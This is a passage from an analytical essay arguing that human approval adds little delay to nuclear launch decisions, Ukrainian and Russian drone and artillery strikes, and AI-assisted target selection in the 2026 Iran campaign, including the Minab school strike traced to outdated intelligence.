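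In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Dumbacher, who worked on the commitment as a US official, regards it as a safeguard against handing the decision to machines. The commitment is a political statement with no way to check compliance, and it does not cover the software that produces the warning. Under it, a leader could still have only two minutes to act on an AI system's assessment. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle into "operational safeguards". One such safeguard might be a rule that warning officers can always see the raw data.

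North Korea's constitution, by contrast, now requires an immediate, automatic nuclear launch if Kim Jong Un is killed, according to a Telegraph report cited by Dagens. The change reportedly followed the killing of Iranian leaders. If the rule works as described, a mistaken report of Kim's death could start a nuclear war.

### A second approver

The United States already requires several people to cooperate in a launch, but only after the president has decided. Four officers take part in firing a submarine's missiles. Five crews of two control each squadron of 50 ICBMs, and two crews are enough to launch, so six of the ten officers could refuse without stopping the launch. These rules prevent unauthorized launches but do little to stop a bad order, because the crews have almost no information about why the president gave it.

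Officials have sometimes tried to add an informal check. In 1974 James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, told officers to come to him or the secretary of state if President Nixon ordered a launch. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told officers around the end of Trump's first term to call him if they received such an order. Officers had no legal duty to obey either instruction.

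Several proposals would create a formal check. The *Los Angeles Times* opinion piece *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026) calls for consultation with congressional leaders. The other proposals in the table, which Knight-Boyle describes, would require approval or certification.

| Proposal | Who else takes part | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, 2025 | Congress must approve | Nuclear first strikes |
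| Bill by Representative Scott Peters, 2025 | The secretary of defense certifies to Congress that the order is valid and legal | Nuclear first strikes |
| Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, 2017 | The secretary of defense certifies that the order is valid, the attorney general that it is legal | All launches except under enemy attack |
| Los Angeles Times, 2026 | Congressional leaders are consulted | First use, with possible exceptions for declared wars and imminent nuclear attack |

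The need for speed is a weak objection to these proposals because they don't cover retaliation under attack. Feaver distinguishes between the military waking the president and the president waking the military. In the second case, the president raises the idea of a nuclear strike, no missile is on its way, and there is usually time to consult. Blair warned in the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that a procedure built for speed could let a president rush commanders into an unjustified first strike.

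Knight-Boyle also objects that giving an official a veto over an elected president may be unconstitutional, that officials the president appointed may not stand up to him, and that lawyers could disagree about whether an attack is imminent, which might cause confusion or weaken deterrence. *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (2021), a law article, argues that Congress can constitutionally regulate the process.

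Her most practical objection to requiring a second approver for every launch is that the United States could be unable to respond if that person was dead, out of reach or opposed. Requiring the second person's approval only for launches before any warhead has exploded would avoid this. If the approver could not be reached or said no, the president would have to wait, but could still order submarines to retaliate without a second approval once the attack was confirmed. The United States might lose ICBMs in their silos while the president waited, which supporters of launch under attack would consider unacceptable.

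The second approver should also have independent information. The secretary of defense would hear the same briefing as the president, just as USS Vincennes's superiors relied on the ship's own mistaken report in 1988. The NORAD commander might be a better choice, because NORAD's crews can see whether the radars agree with the satellites. Already, a NORAD report of "no confidence" at minute 4 would normally mean that nobody calls the president.

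Congress is unlikely to adopt any of these rules soon. Dumbacher notes that few members have signed on to bills limiting a first strike, and Knight-Boyle doubts that any president will limit his own authority. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is giving the president more options for deterring or responding to "a nuclear contingency", according to September testimony by Elbridge Colby, an under secretary, quoted in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein 2026).

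## Detection-to-strike times measured in the Russia-Ukraine war

Both armies in Ukraine claim to hit targets within minutes of finding them, and people who think human approval has become too slow often cite these claims. Most of these strikes are urgent because the target may drive away, not because a missile is incoming. The published times are hard to compare because they are measured between different steps of the kill chain, and none of them covers the approval step alone.

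### Published times and what they cover

Most figures for Russia come from researchers. RUSI's *Russia’s Artillery War in Ukraine* draws on Ukrainian soldiers' accounts and Russian military journals. CEPA, a Washington think tank, relies on Russian reports about delays in the first year of the invasion. *The Evolution of Russia’s Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) traces how Russian strikes changed up to May 2026.

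The Ukrainian figures mostly describe Delta, software that puts drone video, radio intercepts, satellite images and soldiers' reports on one shared map. The figures come from people with reasons to praise Delta: a deputy defence minister in Business Insider's *Ukraine's digital war tool cut the time between finding and striking*, Ukraine's 8th Corps in Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes*, and a battalion's chief of staff in Méheut and Konovalova's New York Times article *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon* (2026). Army Technology, a trade news site, quotes one unnamed observer on both armies.

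| Side and period | Weapon | Time | Start and end points | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2014–15 | Artillery | Minutes | Not exact | Researchers' summary of battles in the Donbas |
| Russia, 2022 | Artillery | Close to 3 hours | Detection to firing | Recollections of Ukrainian soldiers under fire |
| Russia, 2022 | Artillery | Up to 4 hours | Not given | Russian reports, cited by CEPA |
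| Russia, early years of the invasion | Artillery | 3 minutes at best, 30 in other cases | A "targeting cycle" | RUSI, with no method given |
| Any army | 155 mm shell to 25 km | 75 seconds | Firing to impact | Physics |
| Ukraine, before and after Delta | Not given | Up to 72 hours before, about 2 minutes now | Detection to passing on the data | A deputy minister |
| Ukraine's 8th Corps, to 2026 | Drones or artillery | Up to 3 days before, minutes now | Old figure: waiting for a decision. New figure: sighting to strike | The corps's own statement |
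| Ukraine's Khartiia Corps, to 2026 | Artillery | At least 20 minutes before, 3–5 now | Report of a position to first rounds fired | One battalion's chief of staff |
| Both | Not given | 5 minutes (tactical), 30 minutes (operational) | A "decision cycle" | One unnamed observer |

The 2022 figures of three and four hours are rough because soldiers under fire can only guess when the enemy first noticed them. Delays also varied a great deal that year. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans mention a Ukrainian battery that was still getting into position when Russian artillery, guided by a drone, hit it.

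The 72 hours cited by Yurii Myronenko, Ukraine's deputy defence minister for innovation, ran from detecting a target to relaying the data for a strike, and did not include aiming or firing. The two minutes he gives for "the cycle" today probably cover the same steps, but Business Insider's headline refers to the time between finding and striking. His wording also mixes an average with a maximum, so it doesn't show how long a typical target took.

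The Khartiia figure changed as others repeated it. The chief of staff was estimating how long artillery took to fire after a unit reported an enemy position. The estimate left out the time needed to find and identify the target, as well as the shell's flight, which would add another 75 seconds at 25 km. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* presented this one officer's estimate as the whole system's time between detecting a target and striking it, and the headline applied it to drones.

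The old Ukrainian figures also differ by a factor of more than 200, from the 20 minutes the Khartiia officer remembers to 72 hours. Both are probably right, but for different cases. A battalion that reports a target to its supporting guns can get a quick answer, while a request that goes up through several headquarters can wait for days.

### Where the time goes

An artillery strike consists of detection, identification, approval, aiming and the shell's flight. According to an official claim in UNITED24 Media's *AI-Powered Battle Network*, Ukrainian software detects a target in 2.2 seconds on average and finds 70% of enemy equipment, so people have to find the rest.

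In a three-minute cycle against a target 25 km away, flight takes 75 seconds, which leaves 105 seconds for the other four steps. RUSI considers three minutes close to the physical limit. If an officer spends 15 seconds looking at the picture and approving the strike, that takes up about 8% of a three-minute cycle but less than 1% of a 30-minute one.

Some approvals have taken much longer than 15 seconds. In the 8th Corps, a scout who found a target had to write a report, pass it up the chain of command and wait for a decision, which the corps says sometimes took up to three days. Presumably, most of the delay came from paperwork waiting on desks rather than officers considering the target. Euromaidan Press links the wait to a Soviet habit of top-down decisions, in which junior officers fear punishment for acting against a superior.

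The corps's remedy is Target Hub, a part of Delta that removes the report and the wait. A scout marks the target on the map, and the software lists the units that can hit it. A person still sends one of them the order, but fewer people handle the request.

The dates suggest that a shared map alone was not enough to speed up strikes. Myronenko credited Delta with a two-minute cycle in November 2025, but the 8th Corps did not announce the end of its three-day waits until March 2026. Its soldiers had presumably been able to see targets on the map for some time while they waited for permission to attack them.

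Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works* attributes delays between detection and strike to handoffs. James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor, wrote it after six months with the American mission that supports Ukraine. He describes an American drone crew that watches a vehicle on one system, reports it by voice or chat, and sends a screenshot to a staff section, where soldiers type the coordinates into other programs. The vehicle may leave before they finish.

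In the Ukrainian units he observed, commanders set priorities, boundaries and restrictions beforehand and give the authority to attack to the lowest level able to use it. This is advance authorization, though a person still chooses each target. Once a target is on the map, the reconnaissance crew can keep watching it while an analyst checks the identification and a strike crew works out whether it has the range and the right warhead.

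A second approver could work in the same way. If a strike crew needs three minutes to get ready, another officer can study the video during that time, and the second approval delays the strike only if the officer takes longer than the crew.

The number of strikes isn't a serious obstacle either. Troops logged more than 200,000 drone strikes in June 2026, or over 6,600 a day, according to *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. If a second officer spent two minutes on each, the work would take 220 hours a day, which 28 officers could do in eight-hour shifts. Including failed attempts might double or triple that number, and bursts of attacks would require more officers, but the total would still be small for an army with hundreds of thousands of soldiers.

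The observer quoted in Army Technology expects that eventually "everything will be in milliseconds", and asks whether Western armies can risk keeping a person involved if Russia or China does not. Software may well detect and sort targets that fast, but a shell will still take 75 seconds to fly 25 km. A 15-second human check would take 5% of the five-minute cycle the observer describes.

### Delta, Kropyva and GIS Arta

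Delta came from a volunteer group called Aerorozvidka, which in 2014 was experimenting with reconnaissance drones to help artillery against Russian-backed forces in eastern Ukraine. Co-founder Yaroslav Honchar told Méheut and Konovalova that target reports reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, often after the target had gone. The group responded with a shared digital map, which CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* dates to 2016. Honchar says the army preferred paper maps and radios for years.

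Ukrainian units also use Kropyva and GIS Arta. Kropyva, which Janes describes as another popular system for following the battle, runs on tablets and helps gunners calculate their aim. GIS Arta shortens the search for a shooter by matching reported targets with guns in range. Both programs handle steps that come after somebody has found a target, and neither removes the decision to fire.

In an underground command post using Delta, the screen highlights a Russian soldier running along a line of trees. A duty officer enters the soldier's coordinates, a marker appears on the map of every unit nearby, and three attack drones are in the air within minutes. The first one misses, and the officer sends the video and the location to two other teams. The same article says that drones can spot and hit anything that moves "within seconds", which may be true of a drone already overhead, but this attack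 took longer.

### Strelets and the Russian reconnaissance-fire system

Russia planned for fast strikes long before the invasion. In the 1980s, Soviet theorists proposed a "reconnaissance-fire complex", which would connect scouts directly to artillery and guided shells, and a "reconnaissance-strike complex" for targets deeper in enemy territory. Strelets, a portable military computer that sends target data from observers to guns, was meant to make the reconnaissance-fire complex work.

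In 2014–15, Russian units in the Donbas often struck within minutes of detecting a target. They were fighting over small areas, and each battalion-sized group had its own drones and guns. This approach failed on the much longer front of 2022. CEPA attributes the failure to too few drones, slow analysis of intelligence, broken communications and unclear areas of responsibility, and reports that most army units either had no Strelets computers or misused them. Of these problems, only the unclear areas of responsibility have much to do with approving strikes.

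Russian gunners fell back on firing large numbers of shells. Under Soviet tables, 12 howitzers fire 600 shells within 15 minutes at infantry spread over 33 hectares. Most infantry take cover in the first minute, so gunners try to fire most of the shells in the first five or six minutes. The effect on such a target depends on how many guns fire together, and skipping an approval beforehand doesn't make them fire faster.

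The system has improved since then, which CEPA credits to large numbers of drones, ordinary smartphones, Starlink terminals and command centres that receive all the video in one place. Some officers have also saved time by shortening the chain themselves, letting people closer to the fighting decide. According to Russian journals, one officer sent his requests straight to battery commanders, bypassing the artillery commander, and another turned infantrymen into a temporary platoon with three mortars that could fire without further clearance.

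### Drones that carry both camera and warhead

Artillery usually needs one crew to find the target and another to hit it. A strike drone carries both a camera and a warhead, so the pilot who finds the target can attack it without sending the coordinates to anyone. Russia's Lancet, a winged drone that dives into its target, works this way, and so do the small piloted first-person-view (FPV) drones that both armies use near the front.

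Strike drones are much slower than shells. At 25 m/s, a drone takes more than 13 minutes to fly 20 km. They shorten the part of the cycle that matters for a moving target, which is the time between the pilot's last chance to decide and the impact. Suppose a truck is driving at 30 km/h:

- A gun crew firing from 25 km away decide 75 seconds before impact. The truck covers 625 m in that time, so an unguided shell aimed at its old position misses, however quickly anyone approved the shot.
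- A drone pilot circling above the road sees the truck 1 km away and reaches it in 40 seconds. The pilot can steer after the truck and spend most of the 40 seconds checking whether it is a military one.

The pilot therefore decides while the drone is in flight, so the decision adds almost no time to the cycle. In the earlier calculation, this moves the last useful moment for a decision from launch to the final second or two before impact.

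Russian crews sometimes fly the Lancet alone and search with its camera, but it stays in the air for only about 40 minutes. More often, a second drone such as the Z-16, which can fly for four hours, watches the target and relays the Lancet's signal. The second drone's operator sees whether the strike worked and can order another.

According to Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, the usual Russian procedure by 2024 had three stages. Artillery shelled the position to keep the Ukrainian crew down, and Lancets then attacked one after another. If none hit, a drone marked the target with a laser for guided shells. A Ukrainian artillery officer described two Lancets in succession and a third ten minutes later. This is far slower than a three-minute cycle, but the two researchers judge that it became very effective. If an observer keeps the target in sight, there is time for several slow attempts.

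### Automatic guidance in the last seconds

With automatic terminal guidance, a pilot marks a target on the screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it for the rest of the flight. The software is mainly a defence against jamming, because the drone can finish its flight after losing the pilot's signal. Lancets had some form of this guidance by the end of 2023.

Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite figures from a man who fought on Ukraine's side. About 43% of FPV drone missions ended in a hit, jamming stopped about 31%, and in another 10% the warhead failed to explode. If these percentages all refer to the same missions, software that overcame jamming completely could raise the hit rate to 74% at most. The actual gain would be smaller, because jamming can cut the link before the pilot has chosen a target, and the software can lose track of the target.

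Andreasen reports that experienced Ukrainian pilots often prefer to fly the last seconds themselves because they destroy more targets that way. They can shift the aim to a weak spot, handle a target partly hidden by trees, and notice when the software has locked on to the wrong object. He expects this preference to change as the software improves. For now, pilots use the automatic mode as a fallback when the link to the drone is failing, and weapons that search for, choose and attack targets entirely on their own remain uncommon.

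Automatic guidance therefore adds reliability much more than speed, and the pilot can no longer call off the strike once the link is lost. A drone that loses its link 500 m from the target flies on for 20 seconds at 25 m/s, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. This matters more in a village than over an empty field. With a fibre-optic cable, the pilot stays in control until impact.

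### When a few minutes decide the result

The strongest case for speed is against artillery crews who move after firing. RUSI's interviewees said that Russian guns stay 12 to 15 km behind the front, come forward to fire, and withdraw as quickly as they can. Suppose a drone sees a gun's first muzzle flash, and shells land on its position three minutes later, after a 15-second approval. Without the approval, they would land 15 seconds sooner, which would help only if the gun left in the last 15 seconds of those three minutes.

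A two-minute consultation would be a bigger handicap, because every gun that leaves between about three and five minutes after its first shot would escape. Crews try to leave in about that time, so there may be many such guns. This kind of duel therefore leaves time for a single quick check, but not for a call to another headquarters for each shot. Officers could decide beforehand that any gun seen firing from open country is a target.

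Moving has become a less reliable escape, because drones can follow a gun. Russian Lancet drones have hit guns on the road, so Ukrainian crews keep them in "cold" hides under netting, drive to a "hot" hide to fire, and often move away from the gun afterwards in case a Lancet hits it. LostArmour, a pro-Russian website that collects videos of strikes, counted just over 1,800 Lancet attacks in 2024, about 1,300 of them on artillery. A hit shown on video doesn't always destroy the gun. One Ukrainian officer told RUSI that his gun still worked after he had seen it "destroyed" online several times.

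A missed gun may also be found again, like the rocket truck described earlier. One officer showed Méheut and Konovalova Delta's record of a Russian howitzer, which listed its first sighting, the number of attacks on it and the units that made them. The next unit to find the gun can use the record to avoid repeating failed tactics or striking a gun that is already disabled.

### Depots, bridges and trenches

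Strikes on depots and trenches, like those on bridges, can be much slower. In the opening days of the invasion, a Russian bombardment destroyed half the vehicles of Ukraine's 59th Brigade, and captured maps show that planners had marked the brigade's positions beforehand. That strike depended on good information and did not need a fast detection-to-strike cycle. Russia now attacks dug-in positions with glide bombs, which steer by satellite to fixed coordinates.

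Reports of faster kill chains sometimes use such targets as examples. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Shortens Kill Chain by 90 Percent Using Direct-to-Soldier Satellite Images* reports that satellite images now reach a soldier's device in as little as 15 minutes. Previously, review in Kyiv could delay them for hours or days. In its example, a Ukrainian brigade noticed fresh tyre tracks at a former farm building, concluded it was an ammunition depot, and destroyed it with drones.

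A depot is one of the least fleeting military targets. Moving the ammunition would have taken the soldiers inside many hours, and a satellite or drone might have seen the trucks. The brigade benefited from getting the pictures, because images were often out of date on arrival under the old system, but it did not need to attack within minutes. A second analyst could have spent an afternoon checking that the building was no longer a working farm. Such a check is more useful now that the review in Kyiv is gone.

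### Launchers and trucks far behind the front

Air-defence batteries and rocket launchers are harder targets because they are valuable, mobile and often out of reach of small drones. In 2022 Russian officers sent target data on Ukrainian air defences to commanders in Moscow, who passed it to the military districts, where planners added it to a 24-hour strike plan. A battery that moved every few hours could easily be gone before the strike. Decisions took too long, but the delay came from the route the data took and the daily timetable.

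Russia has since got better at hitting mobile targets behind the front. CEPA reports that Russian strikes on air defences and on HIMARS, the American-made rocket launchers, rose steadily from the second half of 2023, often using Iskander ballistic missiles. It suggests that Russia may have attached Iskander units to army artillery brigades, which would let a commander nearer the front order the launch. Ukraine lost Patriot launchers near the front in early 2024. A drone spotted them in a convoy shortly before the missile arrived, according to a Forbes report cited by Kaushal and Cranny-Evans. The two researchers still describe Russia's ability to hit moving targets at this depth as intermittent.

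Part of the difficulty is the missile's flight time. By the earlier formula for ballistic missiles, a 100 km flight takes about 143 seconds. A launcher driving at 50 km/h covers 2 km in that time, so a missile sent to its last known position would miss. The drone crew usually have to follow the launcher until it parks to reload or hide, or guess where it will be. While they follow it, officers have time to identify it, agree on the strike and prepare a missile, so they only need to give the order to fire when it stops. Losing sight of the launcher is probably a greater risk than slow approval.

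Ukraine now attacks Russian supplies in a similar way. The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* reports attacks by AI-assisted drones on trucks, fuel tankers and railway wagons up to 150 miles (240 km) behind the front. At 50 m/s, a drone needs 80 minutes to get that far. A truck seen before launch will have moved on by then, so the drone has to find one when it arrives.

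If the video link still works, a pilot can choose the truck, and the flight of an hour or more leaves plenty of time to get a pilot on duty. If the link fails, either the drone aborts the attack or its software chooses the target. The argument for autonomy at this distance depends on the risk of losing the radio link. An army can weaken that argument by improving its links or by limiting the drone to a stretch of road that carries only military traffic, though such limits are harder to set on a highway that civilians also use.

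### Adapting over weeks and months

Ukrainian units also value being able to change their equipment and methods quickly, though this takes longer than a strike. The 8th Corps tested Target Hub in two months of combat and adjusted it based on soldiers' feedback. Army Technology credits Ukraine with turning ideas into working systems within months, while Western purchasing takes far longer.

Russia adapts as well. Near Pokrovsk, it brought in hundreds of drone operators whose drones used a radio frequency that Ukrainian jammers did not cover, and attacked a weaker unit. Several villages had fallen by the time the Ukrainians adapted. Even if the defenders had approved every strike instantly, they could still have lost ground because they could not jam the Russian drones. Rubicon, a Russian drone unit, hunts Ukrainian drone crews, radars and jammers, and reportedly destroyed 70% of the drone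 units in one brigade. A brigade with fewer drones finds fewer targets, however quickly it can strike them.

Rapid software changes make it harder for people to review and authorize a weapon before it is used. If engineers update a drone's guidance software every few weeks, the drone a commander authorized in January may be a different weapon by March, and a six-month review would always be out of date. Testers could keep up by checking each update against a fixed set of recorded attacks, including some with civilian vehicles in view, and sending only the failures to senior officers. Spending 15 seconds checking a single target doesn't slow the updates or their testing.

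## Choosing targets in advance and planning a campaign

Most targets in a large air campaign are fixed, such as buildings, runways and bridges. Staffs can choose them days or years before an attack, which gives intelligence officers, lawyers and commanders time to reject a target. The 2026 war against Iran is the best recent test of how they use that time, because US forces used AI to prepare target lists and hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day.

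### From objective to strike

US doctrine describes a targeting cycle that starts with a commander's objectives and ends with an assessment of the damage. For example, a commander might want to stop enemy speedboats from attacking tankers, and an analyst might propose bombing a boat workshop in a port town.

1. Objectives: the commander states what the strikes should achieve. Political leaders can object here, for example by ruling out attacks on ports that import food.
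2. Target development: analysts work out what the workshop does, where exactly it stands and what the enemy would lose without it. A colleague can object that the enemy has three other workshops.
3. Vetting: intelligence officers who did not build the case check the evidence. They can reject it or ask for newer pictures.
4. Legal review: lawyers check the workshop against the law of war and the rules of engagement, and staff compare it with a no-strike list of places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Lawyers only advise, but a commander who ignores a written objection takes a personal risk.
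5. Collateral damage estimate: specialists calculate how far blast and fragments would reach and how many civilians might be there. They can ask for a smaller bomb or a night attack. If the estimate exceeds a limit in the rules of engagement, the decision goes to someone more senior.
6. Prioritised list: officers from the air, land and naval forces argue about which targets come first, and the joint commander approves the result. Any of them can argue for leaving the workshop until later.
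7. Air tasking order: planners assign aircraft, weapons and times. They can object that no suitable aircraft is free.
8. Strike and assessment: a pilot who sees children in the yard can break off, but a ship's crew launching a cruise missile sees only the mission data. Afterwards analysts report what the strike destroyed and whom it harmed.

An air tasking order covers 24 hours of flying, and staffs usually start work on it about 72 hours before the flying begins. Roughly, they rank proposed targets on the first day, match them with aircraft and weapons on the second, and issue the order on the third so that crews can plan. The 72 hours limit how soon a newly found target can enter the plan, but not how many targets a force can hit per day, because staffs start a new order every day and work on several at once. Commanders get around the delay by keeping some aircraft ready without assigned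 targets.

Much of the checking can be done before the 72 hours start. US Central Command keeps a database of thousands of potential targets in Iran and elsewhere in its region, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. Staff have had plenty of time to review a file that has been in such a database for years, but the file may be out of date.

### What Maven speeds up

The Maven Smart System, built by the US company Palantir, now handles much of the work between the raw intelligence and the final reviews. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition software draws yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite or drone pictures. A user can pick one, compare the aircraft that could attack it by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's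 AI chief, said staff used to need eight or nine systems for this. Maven also includes Anthropic's large language model Claude, which can answer questions about documents and look for patterns in thousands of detections.

Software can probably save the most time in collecting information. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Maven project, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If that is roughly right, an hour's work on a target included less than two minutes of analysis. If software cut the collecting to two minutes, an analyst could think about the target for ten minutes, more than five times as long as before, and still finish in 12.

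In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS calls this the most striking public measure of the gains. But it compares an exercise with a war, and it doesn't show how many targets the smaller cell got wrong. A cell of 20 also has far fewer people who might notice a mistake or refuse an order.

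The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) comments on this problem in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study it commissioned. It warns that when one program merges steps that separate people used to carry out, the user may only be able to approve or reject the result. The ICRC thinks that relying on a single program's output is unlikely to satisfy the legal duty to assess all available information. It accepts that such programs can help commanders meet that duty if users can challenge the output and check it against another source.

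David Deptula, the retired general who was the main attack planner for the 1991 Gulf War air campaign, told Schogol that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI controlling it. By that standard, Maven only supports it. But a program that selects and summarises the evidence can greatly affect the outcome without making the final decision.

### What officials and reporters say about Iran

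Officials have released a few figures on the campaign, which began on February 28, 2026. Stanley gave some in his sworn declaration, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, gave others in a video that DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* summarises. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count from April.

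Accounts of how staff used the software come from the press and mostly rest on unnamed sources. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) draws on officials involved in a Pentagon inquiry. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* cites Washington Post reporting, and Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate.

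| Claim | Who made it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, with the help of AI | Stanley, under oath | Schogol |
| More than 5,500 targets by about March 11; AI can turn work that took hours or days into seconds | Cooper | DefenseScoop |
| More than 13,000 targets in 38 days | The White House | Arms Control Association |
| 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks | CSIS | Al-Monitor |
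| Maven with Claude suggested hundreds of targets and gave their coordinates | The Washington Post | Washington Examiner |
| Preparing target lists, which used to take hours, took several minutes | Unnamed officials | Los Angeles Times |

None of these claims shows how long a person looked at each target. Cooper said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", but he did not name the AI systems or the steps they had shortened. Al-Monitor reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. According to Hvylya, one of the Post's sources said that Maven and Claude had turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations". It is unclear from that quote whether people had spent those weeks thinking or copying data between systems.

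If US forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day and 2,000 in the first four days, they averaged about 330 a day over the next three. The pace was therefore highest on the first day, which planners had the most time to prepare for.

### Half an hour for each target

If each of 1,000 targets gets a 30-minute review by someone who did not propose it, the reviews take 500 staff-hours, so 63 reviewers could finish them in one eight-hour shift. The number of reviewers needed falls quickly if the work starts earlier.

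| Time for the reviews, at eight hours a day | Reviewers for one check | Reviewers for two separate checks |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 63 | 125 |
| Three days, as in the air tasking cycle | 21 | 42 |
| Three weeks | 3 | 6 |

Planners for the Iran campaign may well have had three weeks, since Cooper was already aboard an aircraft carrier in the Arabian Sea on February 7. They probably did not know that early which targets would make the list, but 15 people could have reviewed 5,000 candidates in three weeks to be safe. At the later pace of 300 to 500 targets a day, 19 to 32 reviewers could have kept up.

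Real reviews vary more than this. Some targets need a lawyer for half a day, others need an image specialist, and everyone involved needs access to secret files. Even if the true number is three times as high, a military can overcome this staffing limit by training more people, starting earlier or attacking fewer targets on the first day.

### Why commanders hurry

The strongest reason to hit many fixed targets at once is that the enemy can move what is in them. After the first explosions, it drives missile launchers out of their sheds, flies aircraft to other bases and moves commanders out of headquarters, so a strike the next day may hit an empty site. According to the Los Angeles Times, Pentagon officials had to find strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond.

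Delay can also lead to deaths. Cooper said that Iran fired more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the early days of the war. By March 10, US officials said, Iran's missile attacks had fallen by 90% and its drone attacks by 83%. Strikes on launch sites presumably caused some of that drop, and delaying them by a day would have let more missiles through.

These are good reasons to launch the first strikes together, but they don't justify a short review, because the attacker decides when to start and can check the target list beforehand. In *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, Watson argues that when a military cuts its targeting cycle from hours to minutes, the enemy has less chance to adapt, and that the advantage goes to whoever can "decide faster without losing control". That applies once fighting has begun and the enemy is reacting. Before the first strike, the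 enemy can't see how long the list took to prepare, so preparing it faster doesn't add surprise. Watson also wants governments to regulate speed, partly because rapid cycles leave leaders less time to correct errors in a crisis.

After the first day, speed matters mostly for moving targets, for which a 72-hour cycle is too slow.

Staff officers may still face a deadline that someone far above them has chosen and they can't change, as when a president orders a war at a few days' notice. Their commander can still decide what to do with targets that nobody has checked in time. If reviewers finish 700 of 1,000, the other 300 can move to the second or third day. Reviewers can start with the targets that would lose the most value if the strike were delayed, checking a shed full of launchers before an office block.

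The ICRC notes that militaries also recognise slowing down, or "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties, and cites a 2016 US Army guide.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168 children and 14 teachers. The school was on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, a top target, and its site had once been part of the base, according to The New York Times (2026).

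An intelligence error on the target list was the probable cause, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported within two weeks. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target, Just Security reports, and Central Command worked out the coordinates from the agency's outdated data, according to CNN reporting carried by the television station KEYT. The published accounts describe several chances to catch the mistake:

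- Between 2013 and 2017, satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance that cut the school off from the base.
- An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.
- In 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system with no connection to the main database that informs targeting.
- Before the strike, alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform warned staff to re-verify old intelligence, and officials ignored them for "expediency". Three sources told CNN this, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
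- In the final preparations, the site entered Maven with its old label and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

The accounts of the software differ. The Los Angeles Times reports that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale information, and that nobody knows why. CNN's sources say warnings did appear. Perhaps the warnings were in a different part of the system, or different staff saw them. Better software would help if the warnings never reached the people choosing targets, but if those people dismissed them, the remedy is a rule that takes a target with old evidence off the list until someone rechecks it.

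Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a function that looks for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies.

It is also unclear which satellite images the planners used. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a report that officials relied on images about seven years old that did not show the school. An image from 2019 should have shown the football pitch, so either the images were older than that or someone misread them. If someone misread them, asking for newer ones might not have been enough.

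Haste explains only part of the mistake. Officials in the inquiry said the order for an overwhelming opening assault contributed by leaving less time to finalise targets. But the label had been wrong for about a decade, and the analyst's note was nearly seven years old. Opening a recent image takes a person perhaps one to five minutes, or 17 to 83 hours for 1,000 targets. Three to 11 people could have done that in one shift.

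The Pentagon had also cut the staff most likely to check targets for danger to civilians. After a mistaken strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, the Biden administration set up teams that map where civilians live and work near a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these teams, and Central Command's shrank from ten people to one. At half an hour per target, ten people could have reviewed all the first-day targets in a little over six working days, while one person would have needed 63. No one on the team reviewed the Minab site. Commanders had left the team out of planning, which they were allowed to do because its review was routine but not mandatory.

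Officials are unsure whether such a review would have caught the error. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a database of civilian harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. An assistant that relies on the same targeting database would probably repeat the wrong label.

UN investigators concluded in September that the United States had not taken every practicable step to check what the building was, and that this "went beyond negligence", the Los Angeles Times reports. They found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another the same day, which killed 22 people in Lamerd, were war crimes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Their findings are not binding. Human Rights Watch had already argued in March, in *Iran* (2026),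 that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

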